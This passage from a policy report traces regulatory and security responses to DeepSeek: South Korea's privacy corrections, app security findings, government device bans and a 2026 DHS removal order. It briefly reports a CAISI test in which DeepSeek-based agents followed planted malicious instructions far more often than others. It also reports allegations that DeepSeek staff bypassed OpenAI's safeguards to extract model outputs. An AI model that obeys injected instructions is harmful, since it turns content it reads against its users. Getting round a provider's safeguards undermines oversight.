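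A corrective recommendation is not binding until the company accepts it, which it has ten days to do. Article 63-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act then gives the recommendation the force of a corrective order, and the company must report within 60 days on what it has done. DeepSeek accepted on 28 April and returned to the app stores the same day. It did not need the PIPC's permission, because the suspension had formally been its own decision.

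The PIPC did not fine DeepSeek. In July 2024 it had fined the Chinese shopping platform AliExpress 1.97 billion won (roughly $1.4 million) for a fairly similar offence, sending Korean shoppers' details to foreign sellers without disclosing it. DeepSeek's cooperation may have helped it avoid a fine, though the PIPC has not given that as the reason.

Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described DeepSeek's acceptance as partial. A PIPC official said the commission still needed to see documents before it could verify that the prompts held by Volcano had been deleted. The appointment of a representative is also a little unclear. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek designated one by late February, but the PIPC was still recommending the appointment in April.

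### The follow-up

The PIPC promised at least two follow-up checks, but no detailed results seem to be public. On 28 May 2025 it met with the Chinese government to call for "safe management of personal data", according to the PIPC's *Latest Photo News*. In December it announced that companies and institutions had carried out, or at least submitted a plan for, 103 of the 108 corrective measures due in the first half of the year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) reports these figures but does not mention DeepSeek.

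Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Republic of Korea*, lists an "investigation finding" on 27 November 2025 and marks the matter as concluded. The PIPC issued this finding during the final round of a government competition for good administrative practice. The timing suggests the commission was pleased with how the case had gone, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek had complied with every recommendation. No one has publicly confirmed whether Volcano deleted the prompts.

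On 9 September 2026, the PIPC told DeepSeek and four other companies to improve how they handle privacy requests. All five had done poorly in the PIPC's 2025 assessment of privacy policies, which covered 50 services, according to Digital Today. DeepSeek had answered Korean users' enquiries in Chinese, as NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026) reported. Wrtn, a Korean AI company also among the five, had not answered at all. DeepSeek had published its Korean policy more than a year earlier, but the rights in that policy are less useful to users who can't read the reply.

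### Why South Korea obtained changes sooner

South Korea was faster on most points, but not on all of them:

| Change | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Regional section in the privacy policy | 28 April 2025 | 14 February 2025 |
| Local representative | Late February 2025 | 28 May 2025 |
| Refusing model training | Setting from 17 March 2025 | By email from February 2025; a stated right from December 2025 |
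| End of prompt transfers to Volcano | 10 April 2025 | None announced |
| Storage in China | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Christakis and Raj offer three reasons for the difference. The first is the PIPC's enforcement record. In January 2025, the month of DeepSeek's launch, it ruled on Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service that had sent 40 million users' data to Alipay in China. It imposed fines of 8.3 billion won and ordered Alipay to erase a scoring algorithm built from the data, according to IAPP. An AI company would fear losing a model more than a fine of that size. But the threat was weaker for DeepSeek than for most, because an order to delete R1 could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded. The GDPR's maximum fines were also substantial.

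Christakis and Raj's second reason, South Korea's rules on local representatives, does not fit the dates well. South Korea strengthened those rules in April 2025, but by their account DeepSeek had already designated a representative in February. The stricter rule also applies to foreign companies that already have a business unit in the country, and DeepSeek is not known to have had one.

The third reason is the value of the market. The PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said in March that DeepSeek "considers the Korean market important", according to Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply"* (2025). This is some evidence, but any company would tell its regulator the same. South Korea, with about 50,000 daily users, was not obviously a more valuable market than the EU.

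A simpler explanation is that the PIPC asked for things DeepSeek could do. DeepSeek could meet the seven recommendations with a consent notice, a new setting, a translated policy and a change to its cloud arrangements, without moving its servers out of China. Berlin's commissioner, by contrast, objected to the transfer of data to China. To keep both its German app and its Chinese servers, DeepSeek would have had to guarantee limits on the Chinese state's access to the data, which a private company cannot do.

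DeepSeek's conduct inside Europe supports this explanation. It quickly gave the Greek authority a representative and later settled with Italy's competition authority. In both cases, it could comply without changing its servers.

But the explanation fits Berlin better than the Garante. When DeepSeek denied on 29 January that the GDPR applied, the Garante had only asked questions, much like those the PIPC sent two days later, and had not yet demanded any changes. Most of the faults the Italian order cited, such as the English-only policy and the missing representative, were also as easy to fix as the Korean ones.

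The order of events probably explains some of this. By the time the PIPC emailed, DeepSeek had seen that a flat denial could lead to a ban within a day. It also changed its approach in Europe in February, but there it was dealing with many authorities at once. The PIPC was one authority with one list of demands, which must have been easier to deal with for a company that, as Christakis and Raj note, reportedly had fewer than 200 employees.

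So the demands probably explain more than the PIPC's reputation does, at least for the dispute over storage. Korean users got better information and more control, but their data still goes to China. A European authority could probably have obtained much the same by setting the storage question aside, but that would have left Berlin's main concern unresolved.

### Did the measures slow DeepSeek's growth?

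Christakis and Raj conclude that regulation helped keep DeepSeek's share low in the West but did nothing to slow its global growth. Their main figure is a 960% increase in downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in the nine months after R1's release. The figure comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* rounds it to "nearly 1,000%".

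An increase of 960% means that downloads rose to more than ten times their earlier level. The figure counts downloads of the open weights, not users of the app. The privacy measures applied only to the service that DeepSeek hosts, so a company in Milan could still lawfully download R1 the day after the Garante's order. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use the model, since one copy can serve thousands of users and one developer can download the same files many times. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of whether the privacy measures slowed the app's use.

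Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) is more relevant because it estimates DeepSeek's market share by country. The estimated shares were 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, but low in North America and Europe. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, derives its adoption estimates from usage data from its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, so the results are rough.

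South Korea gives a reason to doubt that the measures caused DeepSeek's low shares in Europe, although low shares are what one would expect if they had worked. DeepSeek had been back in the Korean app stores since April 2025, yet Microsoft found "minimal uptake" there, which it attributes to established alternatives that already met local needs. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% to 30.7% in the second half of the year, the largest rise of any country, so they were not avoiding AI in general. They mostly seem to have preferred ChatGPT. Bans by Korean ministries and companies may also have reduced uptake, and so may bad publicity from the suspension.

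DeepSeek's highest market shares outside China were in countries where US services face restrictions, so it often had little American competition there. It was also often the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers (ClickOrlando, *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, 2026). European regulators had no influence over those restrictions or the phone makers' choice of chatbot.

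A better test would compare Italy, where the app left the stores, with a similar country where it stayed, such as Spain. Microsoft's map is too coarse for this because it sorts most countries into broad bands, the lowest being 5% or less. The privacy measures may well have reduced the number of Europeans using DeepSeek, but the published figures cannot separate that effect from the effect of ChatGPT's appeal.

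## Security findings and bans on government devices

A government can ban DeepSeek from its own devices without the company's cooperation, which helps explain why the bans came so quickly. The US Navy warned its personnel against using DeepSeek on 24 January 2025, before the Garante or the PIPC had written to the company. Over the next two weeks, three security firms published the findings that politicians have cited for such bans ever since.

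### What the security researchers found

On 29 January 2025 the cloud-security firm Wiz reported that one of DeepSeek's databases was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's researchers found the database "within minutes" while mapping DeepSeek's public servers, and it required no password, according to Fortune (2025). It held more than a million log lines, including users' chats, operational details and API secrets (codes that programs use to prove their identity). DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz contacted the company.

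Wiz looked at the database's contents itself, so outsiders could almost certainly read them. Wiz also warned that an intruder could have taken full control of the database and perhaps reached other files on the server, but it did not try to do so itself. Nobody has shown that anyone else got in, though Wiz found the database in minutes and others probably could have found it easily too. The mistake had nothing to do with Chinese law, and DeepSeek could correct it without moving any servers.

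NowSecure, a Chicago firm that screens mobile apps for corporate clients, published its analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app on 6 February. It found that DeepSeek had switched off a safeguard in Apple's operating system that stops apps from sending data over unencrypted connections. It also recorded the app sending some registration and device data without encryption. Anyone controlling a café's Wi-Fi network, for example, could read or alter that data in transit.

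NowSecure found that where the app did its own encryption, it used an obsolete method (3DES) and a "hardcoded" key, one written into the app itself. Every copy of the app contains the same key, so someone who extracts it from one phone can use it to decrypt data from another.

These are fairly solid observations of how the app behaved. The University of Waterloo's IT department said in *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) that it had confirmed the missing transport protection. That support is useful because NowSecure (2025) sells the kind of screening it recommended. But the unencrypted data NowSecure showed was technical information, such as the phone's software version and language, not conversations. Its warning about "tracking and surveillance" was an inference about what someone could do by combining such details with other data.

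NowSecure also reported that the app shared data with ByteDance. The PIPC later found in its inspection that prompts had gone to a ByteDance affiliate.

Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, studied the login system of DeepSeek's website. It found heavily disguised code with a connection to CMPassport.com, a site controlled by China Mobile. The United States has barred China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company, from operating in the country because of its alleged ties to the Chinese government and military. In *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom*, Tsarynny (2025) wrote that the code "could potentially send user login information" to China Mobile.

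The Associated Press asked two academics, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at the University of Calgary, to check the finding. Both confirmed the link, according to the agency's reporter Byron Tau. But neither they nor Feroot saw data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, according to the version of the story in SecurityWeek. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or login methods.

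One plausible innocent explanation is that DeepSeek may have included China Mobile's sign-in service for its domestic users, since Chinese phone companies let customers sign in to apps with their mobile number. In that case, a login from Calgary would not trigger the code. DeepSeek could have explained what the code was for, but the company did not answer the agency's emails, Fortune reported.

### The bans and their legal bases

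Most of the early bans were instructions from government bodies to their own staff. Others relied on existing security rules or, in the Czech case, a cybersecurity law.

| Government body | Date | Basis | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 24 January 2025 | Existing rules on public generative AI | Not addressed |
| Pentagon | From 28 January 2025 | Block on its own networks | Use through an approved US platform continued |
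| US House of Representatives | 30 January 2025 | Notice from its chief administrative officer | Not addressed |
| NASA | 31 January 2025 | Internal memo and network block | Not addressed |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Rules on products that endanger national cybersecurity | Not addressed |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Direction under the government's protective security framework | Not named, though the word "products" could include them |
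| South Korean ministries | February 2025 | Blocks on their own computers | Not addressed |
| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | Governor's executive order | Not addressed |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Warning under the Cyber Security Act, and a government decision | Exempt if run locally |

Of these restrictions, the Navy's was the least specific to DeepSeek. The Navy told personnel not to use the chatbot, but later explained that this reflected existing limits on using any public generative AI, including ChatGPT, for official work, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

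The Pentagon blocked DeepSeek's service after finding that some employees had been connecting to its servers from work computers, Bloomberg reported at the time. Staff could still use a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an approved American platform that did not send their prompts to China. NowSecure similarly advised its clients to remove the app and then run the model themselves, use a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft, or choose another AI product.

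The House had treated Microsoft's Copilot, an American product, in much the same way. It barred Copilot in 2024 because congressional data might reach unapproved cloud services, then announced in September 2025 that it would introduce the product with extra legal and data protections, according to TechSpot. DeepSeek would find it much harder to win such a reversal while its own servers are in China.

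South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the chatbot over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). These blocks were separate from the PIPC's suspension of downloads and not conditional on any agreement by DeepSeek, so the ministries did not have to lift them when the app returned to Korean app stores in April.

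Taiwan's rules already restricted government use of technology products that endanger national cybersecurity. The digital ministry applied them to DeepSeek, citing cross-border data transmission and leaks. The restriction also covered critical infrastructure.

Australia's Direction 001-2025 required federal agencies to find and remove DeepSeek products, applications and web services, and to block new installations. Newspapers were reporting the direction by 4 February, so accounts that date it to 25 February are wrong. The error may come from confusion with the next direction in the series, issued later that month against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

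Virginia's Executive Order 46, signed by Governor Glenn Youngkin, cites the security research among its reasons, which few other early bans could do. The Navy and the Pentagon acted before Wiz published its findings, and Australia issued its direction a day before Feroot's report and two days before NowSecure's. They were mostly responding to where DeepSeek kept data and which state could demand it, which were already clear from the privacy policy and Chinese law. The case for the early bans would therefore have changed very little if the technical findings had been wrong.

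The Czech measure came five months later and is the most precise. NÚKIB, the national cybersecurity agency, warned about DeepSeek's applications, websites and API, citing weak data protection, the amount of information collected and the Chinese state's legal powers. Organisations under the Cyber Security Act had to account for the threat in their risk management, and the government separately barred the products from the state administration. NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open models if they run locally, are open to inspection and do not contact the company's servers. A Czech ministry could therefore run R1 in its own data centre, and its prompts would stay there.

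That exemption follows from the reasons for the ban, since a government worried about Chinese access to its data has no need to prohibit a model that sends no data to China. To justify prohibiting such a model, it would have to argue that the model itself is flawed, as US officials eventually did.

### Congress and the House committee's report

On 6 February 2025, two members of the House intelligence committee, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Darin LaHood, announced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121). Fortune (2025) linked the bill to a report Feroot had released the day before. LaHood said that DeepSeek takes Americans' data and "stores the information for unidentified use by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Feroot had found code that could send login data to a state-owned company, but nothing about what the Party does with the data.

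The Senate counterpart, S. 765, applied to the DeepSeek application and any successor "application or service" from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or from a company that High-Flyer owns. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the White House budget office would have had 60 days to write standards for removing the software. The bill's wording closely follows the 2022 law that took TikTok off federal devices. That wording suits an app better than a model, because it is unclear whether R1's weights, running on an American company's servers, would count as an "application".

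Neither bill appears to have reached a floor vote. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

In *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report of 16 April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, censoring answers in line with Party propaganda, copying American models, and relying on Nvidia chips that it may have obtained in breach of US export controls. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

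The committee's claim about data combined storage in China, which DeepSeek openly admits, with a connection to China Mobile, though nobody had observed a data transfer through it. The claim about censorship is much stronger, since anyone can test it by asking the chatbot about Tiananmen Square. The committee's 85% figure matches a test by the AI-security company Promptfoo, in which R1 refused about 85% of 1,360 politically sensitive prompts. Those prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, so the figure does not measure how often DeepSeek refuses questions in general.

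The committee relied largely on OpenAI for the copying claim. OpenAI told it that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and did not publish the underlying records. The accusation has since gained official backing. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models.

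The chip claim relied on an outside estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia processors. Many of those were types that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time, so the total is weak evidence of smuggling. The chip and copying claims are reasons to deny DeepSeek government business, but they have little to do with whether government devices and civil servants' data are safe.

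Congress legislated in December 2025, through the annual defence act and the intelligence act attached to it. The defence provision directs the Pentagon to exclude and remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer. Because the provision names the developers rather than an app, it also covers the open weights, including their use through approved platforms, which the Pentagon had not blocked in January. The intelligence provision applies to the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Civilian departments such as Agriculture or Education still had no common rule.

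### The Homeland Security order of 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) filled that gap with Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01. Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it on 24 July 2026, but the public learned of it only on 19 October, a day before it appeared in the Federal Register as notice 2026-21447.

DHS based its order on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the act, a council of officials from several agencies examines suppliers that may threaten government systems and recommends action. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue orders to civilian agencies, but not to the military or the intelligence services, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by govt agencies* points out. The order also exempts civilian agencies' national security systems and systems that hold compartmented intelligence.

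Bot Mutiny describes two duties. Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, which includes removing them from approved-product lists and online purchasing sites. They must also remove DeepSeek's products, and third-party products built on them, from their systems immediately or apply for an exception. CISA decides on applications, which need a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function. Until the removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor network traffic and log unusual activity.

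Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to apply for an exception. The notice does not explain how to count the days. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. The agencies presumably received the order directly, but a software supplier may not have learned that its product was affected until after its customer's deadline had passed.

The Korea Times notes that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek. The order does affect those that sell software to a civilian agency.

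Most of DHS's reasons concern the hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. Creating an account requires personal information and may allow DeepSeek to "digitally fingerprint" a user, or recognise their device from its technical characteristics. Prompts from officials or contractors could yield "actionable intelligence". DHS also cites critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app.

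The footnotes include DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and NowSecure's analysis. The privacy policy is good evidence of where the data goes. NowSecure's tests were almost a year and a half old when Mullin issued the order, and DeepSeek could have fixed the app in the meantime. This matters little for the outcome, because the concern about Chinese jurisdiction would remain even if the app had no flaws.

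The location of DeepSeek's servers is no reason to remove an open-weight model that runs on an American server. DHS relies instead on its statement that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The malware claim is the less convincing of the two. Weights are essentially large tables of numbers, and the common file format for them does not run code when a computer loads it, although the software files that accompany a model can.

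The evidence for other vulnerabilities is stronger. In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI built AI agents on several models and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents using the American models. An agency whose agent reads incoming email would have good reason to worry about this, wherever the model runs. The same concern would apply to an equally vulnerable model from any other country.

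The hardest part of the order to apply is its extension to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase DHS does not define. It clearly seems to include a help-desk tool that sends questions to DeepSeek's API. It probably also includes a tool that runs R1 on a server in Virginia, since TechSpot and others read the order as covering software powered by DeepSeek's models.

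Beyond that, the scope of "developed using" is unclear. An American company might train its own model partly on R1's answers, which DeepSeek's terms allow, or a programmer might use DeepSeek to write part of a payroll program. Read literally, the phrase could cover both, even though the payroll program would contain no AI. A narrower reading, limited to products that contain or call a DeepSeek model, would fit the stated risks better.

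Even under the narrower reading, agencies must know what is inside the software they buy. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) expects third-party uses to be hard to track. A firewall can block DeepSeek's website, but it cannot detect a renamed copy of R1 inside a supplier's product, so agencies will depend heavily on what suppliers tell them.

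China objected the day the notice was published. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues", and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. The complaint is weak when applied to the chatbot, because few governments would want their officials' prompts on servers that a rival state can search. It is stronger when applied to the undefined clause on third-party products, some of which send nothing to China.

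DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The 2018 Act lets a company answer the council's recommendation and then challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington, but no challenge by DeepSeek is publicly known.
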